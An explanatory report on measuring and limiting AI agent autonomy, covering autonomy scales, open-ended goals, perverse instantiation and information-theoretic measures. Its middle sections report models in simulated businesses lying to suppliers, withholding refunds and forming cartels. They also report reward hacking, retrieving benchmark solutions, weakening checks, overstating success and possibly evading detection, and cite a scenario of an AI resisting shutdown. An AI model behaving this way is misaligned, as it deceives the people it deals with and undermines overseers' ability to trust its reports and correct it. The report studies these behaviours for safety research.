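# Measuring and Limiting the Autonomy of AI Agents with Open-Ended Goals

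## What do autonomy and an open-ended plan mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps, using ordinary software tools such as a web browser, a mailbox, a program that runs code or a payment account. A system that reads a complaint, finds the order, sends a refund letter and pays out the refund is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only drafts the letter is not. Most recent agents use a large language model to pick a tool, read the result and pick again until the work seems finished.

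Researchers and companies have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. OpenAI's definition includes the person the agent works for, and Anthropic's emphasizes who decides how the work gets done. Most of the confusion about autonomy comes from treating these as the same question.

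An example shows the difference between autonomy and an open-ended plan. The owner of a small online shop sets up an agent with a single instruction, to raise the shop's profit over the next six months. The agent can read and send the shop's email, change the prices on the site and pay bills from the shop's account. The owner has not told it which products to discount, which suppliers to write to or how much to spend on advertising.

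### Capability and permission

The shop owner is the agent's principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The agent's capability is what it can do, whether or not anyone allows it. Its authority is what its principal has permitted. Its autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person's involvement. The agent might be capable of negotiating a bank loan but lack the authority to do so because the owner never agreed to any borrowing. It does have authority to change prices, and its autonomy there depends on whether the owner chooses to review every change beforehand or none of them.

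A deployed system at ExxonMobil shows how much an agent's capability can differ from its autonomy. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each of the company's agents on what it can do (C1 to C5) and on what the company lets it do (A1 to A5). One agent repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling sites. When a user types "find and fix data gaps", it locates the gap, reads the logs to find the cause and starts a job that fills in the missing data. It is rated C4 because it plans and finishes a whole workflow from a goal. A C4 system could in principle run at A4, where people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps.

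The company runs it at A3 instead. A human supervisor watches the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them, because a badly judged repair can corrupt every system that draws on the data. Zheng and colleagues add that the same agent could run at A2, where it only recommends repairs and people carry them out. Moving between A2 and A3 requires no new assessment of its capabilities. The ratings rest on the company's own judgement, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much reviewers would disagree to later work. Even so, the example shows that one system can work at either level.

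Frameworks disagree about whether an agent's autonomy can exceed its capability. Zheng and colleagues say capability limits autonomy, so a C1 system, which returns results when someone calls it, can have at most A1 autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with nobody watching. They count it as highly autonomous. The disagreement is partly about what the levels include. In the ExxonMobil scheme, a higher level means both less supervision and a wider scope, from a single task up to a whole organisation, and a calculator has almost no scope. Feng and colleagues call the range of an agent's tools its agency and leave it out of their levels.

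The separation matters for safety because supervision does not change an action's effects. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an action's reversibility depends on the tool and on how hard its effects are to undo in practice, regardless of who authorised it. If the shop agent sends an insulting email to a supplier, the owner's approval does not make the email any easier to take back.

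### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a decision that developers make. To show this they hold everything else constant. One agent, with the same model, tools and computer, receives the same request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) at five levels of autonomy. They name each level after the role left to the user. Applied to the shop, the levels look like this:

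| Level and user's role | How the work divides | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent acts only on request or after approval | The owner decides to cut a price and has the agent draft the announcement |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both work; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | The owner deals with suppliers while the agent rewrites the product pages |
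| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for knowledge and preferences | The agent drafts a six-month plan and asks which customers the owner most wants to keep |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or is about to do something consequential | The agent runs the sales campaign and stops for a yes before it pays a new supplier |
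| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | The owner watches the balance |

The difference between the user as consultant (level 3) and as approver (level 4) is easy to miss because the agent contacts the user at both levels. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with the format of a final report. A level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report. A level 4 agent chooses a format itself and asks the user only to confirm it. The user can still refuse, but the agent has decided which option they consider.

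Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent that consults a second agent at every turn could rank low on their scale even if no human sees any of these exchanges. A measure of how much human control remains must count only human users.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) base their scale on what the system can do unaided, adapting the levels that car engineers use for automated driving. At A.0, the system depends entirely on its principal. At A.1 it can carry out a single task, and at A.2 a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over. At A.3 it handles most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At A.4 it handles all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. They place Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, at A.3 when it has tools, and a Waymo driverless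 car at A.4.

Suppose two shops run identical agents, but one owner approves every payment and the other approves none. Feng and colleagues would put the two agents on different levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would put them on the same level, or close to it, because their scale mostly measures ability, though several of its rows also mention how closely the principal must watch the agent. Their scale suits a regulator who asks what a product could do if its buyer stopped supervising it. Feng and colleagues' levels are more useful to an owner deciding how closely to supervise an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy, the top of their scale, is not a desirable goal because the principal loses control. They make an exception for systems whose effects are wholly contained and whose abilities are both well aligned and significantly limited.

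Another scale, by Mirsky, runs from 0 to 5. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies it to agents that could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files, and places them at level 2. They did these tasks by themselves, but they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence and hand it back to a person, which Mirsky requires for level 3. An agent that learns to stop and ask therefore moves up Mirsky's scale, while an agent designed to ask more often moves down Feng and colleagues' scale. Both rankings are sensible, because knowing when to ask is a capability but having to ask restricts autonomy. A level number therefore means little unless the scale is named, and any other attempt to express autonomy as a number will have the same problem.

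### Autonomy as the absence of a principal

Some writers do not treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent autonomous only when nobody retains authority over what it does. An agent with a mandate is "delegated", however little supervision it gets. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on a principal's behalf, which the principal created and can revoke. A self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is therefore a delegated agent. In Ferreira's view, ownership alone does not make an agent delegated, because a company may own the machine and hold the off-switch without holding a mandate over the agent's behaviour.

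ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, is also strict, but it uses a different criterion. It reserves "autonomy" for systems that can modify their goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight, and uses "heteronomy" for systems that operate under such constraint. Ferreira's definition depends on who can still stop the agent, regardless of where its goal came from. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, criticizes the ISO/IEC definition for contradicting several others in which the goal comes from outside. The US standards agency NIST, for instance, defines the autonomy of unmanned vehicles as their ability to achieve goals assigned by a human operator or another system.

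The strict view is right that while a mandate is in force, somebody answers for the agent and can withdraw its permission, a fact that a scale of supervision can hide. But the view is of little use for the shop, because the owner can revoke the agent's authority at all five of Feng and colleagues' levels. Ferreira's test therefore gives the same answer for an owner who approves each email and an owner who has not looked at the account since March. These owners differ in how much they let the agent do without them, and limits on autonomy change that amount.

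### Bounded tasks and open-ended plans

Autonomy concerns who makes the decisions, which is a separate question from whether the work has a natural end. The standard distinction between bounded and open-ended work comes from writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) contrasts a task-based agent, which carries out short-term goals chosen by its users, with a "Sovereign", which plans strategically over the long term and directs its own open-ended operations. For example, a task-based agent told to paint all cars pink should "just" do that and stop, without painting everything else that might conceivably be a car. Perverse instantiation means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its author's intention.

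What makes a goal a task? Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, requires that an agent can satisfy the goal as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails on every count. The more instructive failure is a goal with a deadline. An enchanted broomstick has to fill a cauldron by one o'clock, and its score $U$ is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full and 0 if it is not. That looks bounded, since no outcome beats a full cauldron. But the broomstick maximises its *expected* score, which equals the probability that the cauldron is full, and that probability never quite reaches 1. Its eyes might be faulty. One more bucket always helps a little, so there is an endless series of plans $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$, each more laborious than the last, with

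$$E[U \mid \pi_1] < E[U \mid \pi_2] < E[U \mid \pi_3] < \dots$$

and the workshop floods. The entry's repair is to accept any plan that gives at least a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron. Now the broomstick can find a good enough plan, carry it out and do no more. Flooding the workshop would still pass the test, though. The new rule takes away the reason for excess without forbidding it.

The shop agent's instruction has the same defect as the broomstick's, and here it is easier to see. The instruction sets a six-month deadline, but no amount of profit counts as enough, and each extra email or price change might add a little more. "Find a plan with a 95 per cent chance of raising monthly profit by a twentieth" would be much closer to a task. The agent would still have to work out how to do it, and would probably revise its ideas as sales figures came in. An open-ended plan is one whose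 steps, and often whose end point, are not fixed when the agent starts. The agent's plan would therefore still be open-ended under the reworded instruction, which fixes the end point but not the steps.

Whether a goal is bounded or open-ended does not determine the agent's level of autonomy. A commenter on the Arbital entry said that people take "task AI" to mean a system that cannot act alone, which is not what the term means. An agent can reorder printer paper, a bounded task, with nobody watching. The shop agent can pursue its open-ended goal at level 1, with the owner making every decision.

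Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists reasons to expect bounded tasks to be safer. The system can ask its user questions before and during the work, it needs only as much power as the task requires, and describing one task safely may be easier than describing everything people value. In the discussion under the entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that such a system needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision, which "will rapidly become impractical". Yudkowsky replied that it should still be much easier to build an agent that keeps its side effects small and reports large ones for checking than to build one that can be trusted to judge harm for itself. They were discussing machines far more powerful than any that runs a shop, but Christiano's objection applies to the shop too, because six months of pricing and purchasing involve many decisions that the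 owner set up the agent to handle.

### Two ways to limit the agent

A consent-based constraint lets the agent act only on what a person has approved. In the shop, the agent may prepare a payment to a new supplier, but it may send the money only after the owner approves.

A measure-based constraint caps or penalises a measured quantity, such as impact on the world, number of steps or spending. In the shop, the agent may spend up to £500 a week as it sees fit.

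People who delegate will often want both. Ferreira suggests that when a principal tells an agent to "take care of my travel", the instruction might turn into a spending cap and a ban on unconfirmed bookings. Ferreira adds that this translation is one of the first places where delegation can fail, since the agent's limits may differ from what the principal meant.

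## What goes wrong when an agent pursues an open-ended goal literally?

The term perverse instantiation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than any person. In one of its examples, a system has the final goal of making people smile. The programmers have jokes in mind, but the system paralyses everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin because that is more efficient. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A system with the goal of making people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres. According to a commentary from the think tank IEET, programmers miss such plans because people's habits of thought keep them from considering most of the odd ways to reach a goal, and a machine may lack those habits.

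*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, points out that the idea is much older than AI and gives genies and King Midas as examples. One reader there noted that fictional genies twist a wish on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson, whereas Bostrom's machine does exactly what the goal says and causes harm as a side effect.

### Perverse plans, faulty scores and mistakes

Perverse instantiation differs from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a faulty score, though the two are easy to confuse. Developers train and test AI systems using scores that only stand in for what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a boat in a simulated race that earned points by speeding in circles to collect power-ups and never completed the course. The boat scored well while failing at its task, whereas Bostrom's machine does make everyone smile,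 as its task required.

The two problems merge when the goal is itself a number. Bostrom imagines a system that aims to maximise its future reward signal, so it seizes the circuit that delivers the reward and holds the signal at full strength. In the shop, an agent that enters false sales in the accounts is exploiting the measure, while one that stops paying refunds actually raises profit, but in a way the owner never wanted.

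Agents can also fail through plain incompetence, which is a different problem and was common in early experiments. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how close the model came to success and the "curious ways that it failed". The Decoder reported that models running simulated shops the same year misread delivery schedules and forgot orders. One agent wrongly concluded that it had to shut the business down and tried to contact an FBI office that did not exist. More capable models make fewer mistakes like these, but they are also better at finding unwanted ways to satisfy a goal.

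Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between malfunction, misuse and misalignment in *The Shadow Self*. They illustrate misalignment with an AI system that summarises patient records in an overcrowded hospital. When staff want the summaries faster, it proposes sending the records to an outside service. Its tools work and nobody has asked for anything harmful. Chen and colleagues tested 21 agents in harmless scenarios of this sort and found that risky behaviour was common, although the rate depended heavily on how they framed the scenario.

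### Why an open-ended goal makes it worse

An agent with an open-ended goal never reaches a point where it has done enough. The shop agent will probably start with plans the owner would approve of, such as better photographs, a clearance sale or a cheaper courier. When it runs out of these, the six months are not over and profit can still go up, but more and more of the remaining plans are ones the owner would have rejected.

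The agent also searches more plans than the owner imagined. Let $\Pi$ be the set of plans it considers, $R(\pi)$ the profit that the accounts show after six months under plan $\pi$, and $V(\pi)$ the value the owner would put on that plan if they knew everything about it. The agent chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} R(\pi).$$

If a more capable agent considers a larger set of plans that includes all of $\Pi$, the highest available $R$ can only rise or stay the same, but $V(\pi^*)$ may fall. The owner probably had in mind a dozen ordinary plans for which $R$ and $V$ rose and fell together. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that when a score depends on only some of the variables an optimiser can change, the optimiser will often push the others to extremes, including variables that people care about.

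Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. Bostrom told Salon (2014) that an AI system trying to make as many paperclips as possible would stop humans from switching it off, because a shutdown would mean fewer paperclips, and would seek as many resources as it could get. An agent running a shop has milder versions of the same incentives. It can earn more by keeping cash the owner wants to withdraw, and it earns nothing once the owner closes its account, so it has a reason to leave bad news out of its reports.

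*Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that such stories project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. But the argument only requires an agent whose goal is easier to reach with more money and time, not one that wants power for its own sake. A commenter under the post raised a better objection, that people settle for good enough and a sensibly designed mind would not chase a single objective. That may well be true of well-designed minds, but it is less reassuring when the principal's only instruction is to raise one number.

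Some evidence suggests that open-endedness can reduce cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) first tried to provoke cheating with an open-ended research project in which agents improved the training of a small language model. In a handful of preliminary runs, they saw no clear cheating, even when they added pressure and set unattainable targets. They attributed this mainly to clear instructions and a strict experimental procedure, but they also think it helped that such a project always offers another legitimate adjustment to try. If the second reason holds, an open-ended goal may be fairly safe while agents still have plenty of legitimate ways to make progress.

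### Three ways to raise the shop's profit

Suppose 60 customers buy a faulty kettle and each asks for a £25 refund. Paying them would cost £1,500, so the agent leaves their emails unanswered. If 30 of them would otherwise have come back and brought in £80 of profit each, the shop has lost £2,400 to save £1,500. Most of that loss comes after the six months in the agent's instruction, so it doesn't count toward the agent's goal.

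The agent also writes to the main supplier, falsely claiming that a competitor has offered the same goods for 10 per cent less. The supplier matches the price, which saves £2,000 on orders of £20,000. This profit is real, and the owner might keep it, but the agent lied in the owner's name to get it.

For the last two months, the agent cancels advertising that costs £1,000 a month and takes half a year to bring in new customers, which raises recorded profit by another £2,000. Nobody has lied, and no customer has a complaint. A human manager with a bonus based on six months' profit might do the same.

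Together the three plans add £5,500 to the accounts, and the instruction allows all of them. If the owner adds "never lie to suppliers", that rules out one plan but still allows the other two. Similarly, Bostrom's programmers protected the facial muscles but not the brain.

### Simulated businesses

In experiments, agents have adopted versions of the first two plans. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It emails wholesalers, researches products and checks its balance, and it directs a second agent that stocks the machine, collects cash and sets prices. The company Andon Labs has since extended the simulation. Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. *AutoVend* (2026)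 lists several newer simulations of shops and supermarkets, and notes that such tests measure accumulated money, whereas most long tests measure progress towards a defined goal. The agent's goal in these simulations is therefore close to the shop owner's instruction.

In early 2026 Andon Labs ran the test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance after a year, according to BusinessDay. The model made $8,017.59, against a previous record of $5,478.16. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it did so partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund. In its end-of-year review the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes, according to Claude World. It also told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had been buying from others, and won a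 40 per cent price cut. In the Arena version, where several agents compete, it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

Later models have not followed a steady trend. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models did, and that it earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old behaviour. Claude Fable 5 invented a competing quote to press a supplier, and in a separate set of business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Despite this misconduct, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude. An agent can be drawn to a perverse plan because it expects a profit, even if the plan turns out to be unprofitable.

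In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs also counted how many agreements with competing agents each model broke. Opus 5 broke 11, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke one. In one of Sol's two cases, it persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14 (Reece, 2026). According to TechFeed, Opus 5 also moved into wholesale without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Anthropic's own audit, published days earlier, had found a lower rate of deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. A good result in a standard audit evidently does not guarantee good behaviour over a simulated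 year of pursuing profit.

These experiments may be limited evidence about a real shop. The phrase "whatever it takes" permits more than the shop owner's instruction did, and the models often realised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because the customers were not real. There might therefore be less of this behaviour in a real business, and Chen and colleagues found that telling a model whether a scenario is real strongly affects its conduct. According to TechFeed, Petersson replies that nobody has shown that models separate simulation from reality as reliably as people separate video games from life. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, whereas a pure maximiser of the kind Bostrom describes would have weighed up the payout. Fable 5 seems to have had scruples but applied them unevenly,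 and the profit goal weakened some of them.

### How often models exploit flaws in a task

Researchers can measure cheating more reliably in software tasks than in simulated shops because they can check each solution against the task's rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models cybersecurity tasks that required them to find a hidden string within stated rules. The share of each model's 475 runs in which it tried to cheat ranged from 7.8 per cent (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1 per cent (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by Kunvar Thaman, measured rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent on tasks with several steps.

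Prasad and colleagues found a much higher rate, 57.1 per cent across seven agents, in data-analysis tasks where they had planted an optional shortcut. In one task the agent had to predict a number $y$ for each row of a table, where

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

A model can legitimately learn $\beta^\top x$ from the columns $x$, but the columns contain no information about the offset $b_e$, which depends on the source of the row, such as a particular device. Because the same devices appeared in the training data and the public test, an agent could look up the offset and get an excellent score that collapsed on new devices. Agents took this kind of shortcut in 82.5 per cent of runs. In half of the runs, the instructions were to get the best score, with no warning against such lookups. An agent that used a lookup in those runs was following its instructions, so its behaviour is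 closer to perverse instantiation than to ordinary cheating.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs that had passed their tests. They counted a violation only where the record showed a deliberate exploit that affected the grade. In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the usual exploit was to retrieve the official solution from the project's version history. Among the tasks they compared, violations rose from 24 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 per cent for Fable 5, then fell to 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's models went from 2 per cent (GPT-5.1) to 68 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) and then to zero (GPT-6 Astra). The test conditions differed between models, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Part of the fall also occurs because a model that stops cheating may fail a task and drop out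 of the comparison. Luo and colleagues estimate that effect at about 7 points for Fable 5.1, far too little to explain the change.

Exploitation on this scale can make a model's abilities hard to measure. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

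The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis that found severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work in nearly 2 per cent of the real coding sessions it examined. OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents during 2026 in which its agents got around restrictions, including cyberattacks in July that Rogero describes as an apparent attempt to cheat on assigned tests. Rogero adds that the models had exploited one of OpenAI's internal software systems for more than two months, and that the company noticed only when this caused a crash in early July.

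### Would a model that understands language know better?

When Bostrom wrote, part of the difficulty was that a programmer would have to define happiness in computer code. Language models have largely removed it, since they can explain what a shop owner means by profit and what the owner would be upset to discover. A commenter under *Superintelligence 12* anticipated the resulting objection, arguing that if a machine can't understand "without disturbing the world", we have no reason to suppose it understands "make ten paperclips".

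Bostrom replied, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its goal is to make people happy, and what the programmers meant matters to it only as a means to that goal. This was speculative in 2014, but there are now comparable cases. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run proposed it as "market stabilization". AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

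Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of awareness in the runs that their judges agreed were reward hacking. Six of the seven agents showed it in most of these runs, from 88.4 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But an agent can know that a shortcut exists without knowing that nobody wants it. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid in 34.7 per cent of its cases. DeepSeek did so in 1.1 per cent, and mostly presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. AISI likewise found that models, when asked afterwards, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they genuinely misunderstood.

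A better test is to state the intention explicitly, which should nearly eliminate the behaviour if misunderstanding is the whole problem. Besides BAITBENCH, three sets of results are relevant: a 2025 METR trial that Rogero reprints, Anthropic's figures on impossible coding problems, summarised in *Reward Hacking*, and the software repair results in *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026).

| Experiment | Exploitation without a warning | With a warning |
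|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial, in Rogero | 80% | 70% to 95%, depending on the wording |
| Prasad and colleagues, seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| Impossible coding problems, Opus 4.6, in *Reward Hacking* | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same problems, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| *Shortcutting the Fix*, attempts | up to 74.6% | single digits |

The 95 per cent came from the most direct wording, a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. But in software repair, a prompt that set out principles almost eliminated the exploits. The objection is therefore right in some settings and badly wrong in others, and an owner cannot tell in advance which kind of setting the shop resembles.

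Training is a plausible reason why a model may understand what a person wants but do something else. It makes any behaviour that scores well more likely, including a successful exploit. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined what the model o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with the program that grades it. The model increasingly favoured the grader as training went on.

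The low rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that developers can also train the habit away, at least on familiar kinds of tasks. But METR wrote before either result that it could become more concerned if visible misbehavior fell sharply in future models, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

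## How can an agent's autonomy be expressed as a number?

Owners can limit how much an agent does alone even when they cannot foresee every plan it might find. Expressing autonomy as a number makes such a limit easier to set and check. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent performs. Feng and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure autonomy and capability separately.

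A useful measure should therefore measure independence rather than skill. The number should stay roughly the same if the shop owner gives the agent a better language model but keeps every approval rule, and it should rise if the owner keeps the model but stops reviewing payments. Somebody must also be able to compute it from data they can get. It should also be hard to game, because a developer who wants a low autonomy rating, or an agent that has learned to exploit scores, may find a way to change the number without changing who makes the decisions.

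The main candidates come from information theory, robotics, computer security and software inspection. None of them passes all three tests.

### Information theory

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) noted in *Autonomy* that quantitative measures of autonomy were surprisingly rare, even in fields that treat it as a basic concept. They tentatively proposed that an autonomous system's next state depends on its own present state, even after accounting for the environment's influence.

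The proposal uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss whose result is certain has 0. Let $S$ be the system's present state, $S'$ its next state and $E$ the present state of the environment. The measure is

$$I(S';S \mid E) = H(S' \mid E) - H(S' \mid S, E).$$

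The first term is how unsure an observer who knows only the environment would be about the system's next state. The second is how unsure the observer would still be after learning the system's present state too. The difference is the information that the system itself supplies. (The full version uses the environment's history as well as its present state, but one step is enough to show how it works.)

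Three simple systems, each with two possible states, give the following scores:

| System | What it does next | $H(S' \mid E)$ | $H(S' \mid S,E)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Takes on the environment's present state | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Fair coin | Lands on either side at random | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Two-state clock | Switches from tick to tock or back | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The copier scores 0 because its behavior can be predicted entirely from the environment. The coin is unpredictable, but it also scores 0 because knowing its last toss doesn't help predict the next one. Both scores are sensible, since neither obedience nor randomness amounts to autonomy. The clock's entry assumes that the observer doesn't know how long the clock has been running and can't infer it from the environment. The observer then can't tell whether a tick or a tock comes next until they learn the clock's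 present state, which lets them predict the next one with certainty.

The clock scores 1 bit, the highest possible score for a two-state system, even though it has no goal and never chooses anything. It scores well because it preserves information about its own past. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a research report on the same measure, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. The measure may suit biologists who want to know whether something keeps itself going, but it can't tell the shop owner how much happens without them, because the formula has no term for a person.

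The measure also becomes unreliable when the system affects its surroundings. Suppose the clock turns on a lamp after every tick and turns it off after every tock. Anyone who sees the lamp can now predict the clock, so the score falls to 0, although the clock works as before. For systems that fully control their environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend leaving $E$ out and using $I(S';S)$, which restores the clock's score to 1 bit. But the shop agent and its competitors respond to each other's prices, and when influence runs in both directions, the correlations could have come from either side. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version that removes this ambiguity if the structure of the interactions is known, which it rarely is in a market.

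A lamp with a push-button shows a more serious problem. Each press switches the lamp between on and off. If you know only whether a passer-by has pressed the button, you can't tell whether the lamp will be on, but you can tell for certain if you also know its present state. The lamp therefore scores 1 bit, the same as the clock, although passers-by control it entirely. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives this pattern, which logicians call XOR, as the standard example of a system and its environment jointly determining what happens next.

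An agent that needs approval can have the same structure. Imagine that the shop agent alternates between answering email and updating prices, switching only when the owner clicks "approve". If the owner's clicks are the environment, the agent scores the full 1 bit, even though it can never switch without the owner. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, suggest it might be better to count only the information that the agent's state supplies by itself. This would correctly lower the score to 0, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate that information.

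Experiments suggest that the score depends heavily on the task. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) computed a version of it for small neural networks that had evolved to follow a path by reading turn signs. In the easiest condition, each sign always meant the same turn. In two harder conditions, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so remembering them helped. The 97 networks that completed every path varied in internal structure, but the score was close to 0 bits in the easy condition and about 1 bit in the harder ones, with very little variation within each condition. Albantakis concludes that the score seems to reflect the demands of the task rather than the properties of the agent. Nobody supervised any of these networks, so a measure of independence from people should have given them all the same score.

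Skill also affects the score, and a more skilled agent can score lower. Ingel and colleagues trained an agent to collect food on a five-by-five grid and found that its autonomy scores fell as it approached the best possible strategy. They think this could be because an optimal strategy leaves less room for varied behaviour.

Computing the measure is hard for complicated systems. In a second experiment, Ingel and colleagues used an agent with a small artificial memory of 32 units. They sorted the memory's contents into 15 ranges and recorded 600 steps at each stage of training. With six possible states of the environment, this gives 15 × 15 × 6 = 1,350 combinations of present state, next state and environment. The state of a language-model agent includes everything it has read and written so far, so a similar table for it would be impractically large. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via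 Granger causality* (2010) proposes a related measure that is easier to apply to real data. It uses regression to estimate how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future, compared with predictions from external variables alone. However, a clock would also score highly on it.

Information theory can provide a number for language-model agents, but the number measures something other than independence from supervision. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) converts the text of an agent's observations and actions into compact numerical summaries, and uses these to estimate empowerment, the most information that the agent's actions can carry about what happens afterwards. Empowerment measures influence over the environment, so a closely supervised agent that runs a whole business could score far higher than an unsupervised agent that can only change the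 price of one kettle.

The original measure is also easy to manipulate. Krakauer and colleagues, who used it to look for the boundaries of biological individuals, showed that both versions stay the same or rise when an observer counts more of the surroundings as part of the system. A developer could therefore keep a shop agent's score low by counting only the language model as the agent and leaving out its notes, its calendar and the other agents it directs.

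### Neglect time and fan-out

Roboticists start with how much of a person's time a robot takes. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich consider a fully autonomous robot "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They want a robot that gets more done for each minute of human attention.

One measure of a robot's autonomy is neglect time. A robot generally becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it, perhaps because it drifts off course or runs into a tree. The user sets a minimum acceptable level of effectiveness, and the neglect time $NT$ is how long the robot stays above that level without attention. Neglect time differs from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can finish.

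The user also has to spend some effort on instructing the robot, called the interaction effort $IE$ and treated here as a length of time. The share of the user's time that one robot takes up is $IE/(IE+NT)$. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once, is the inverse:

$$FO = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}.$$

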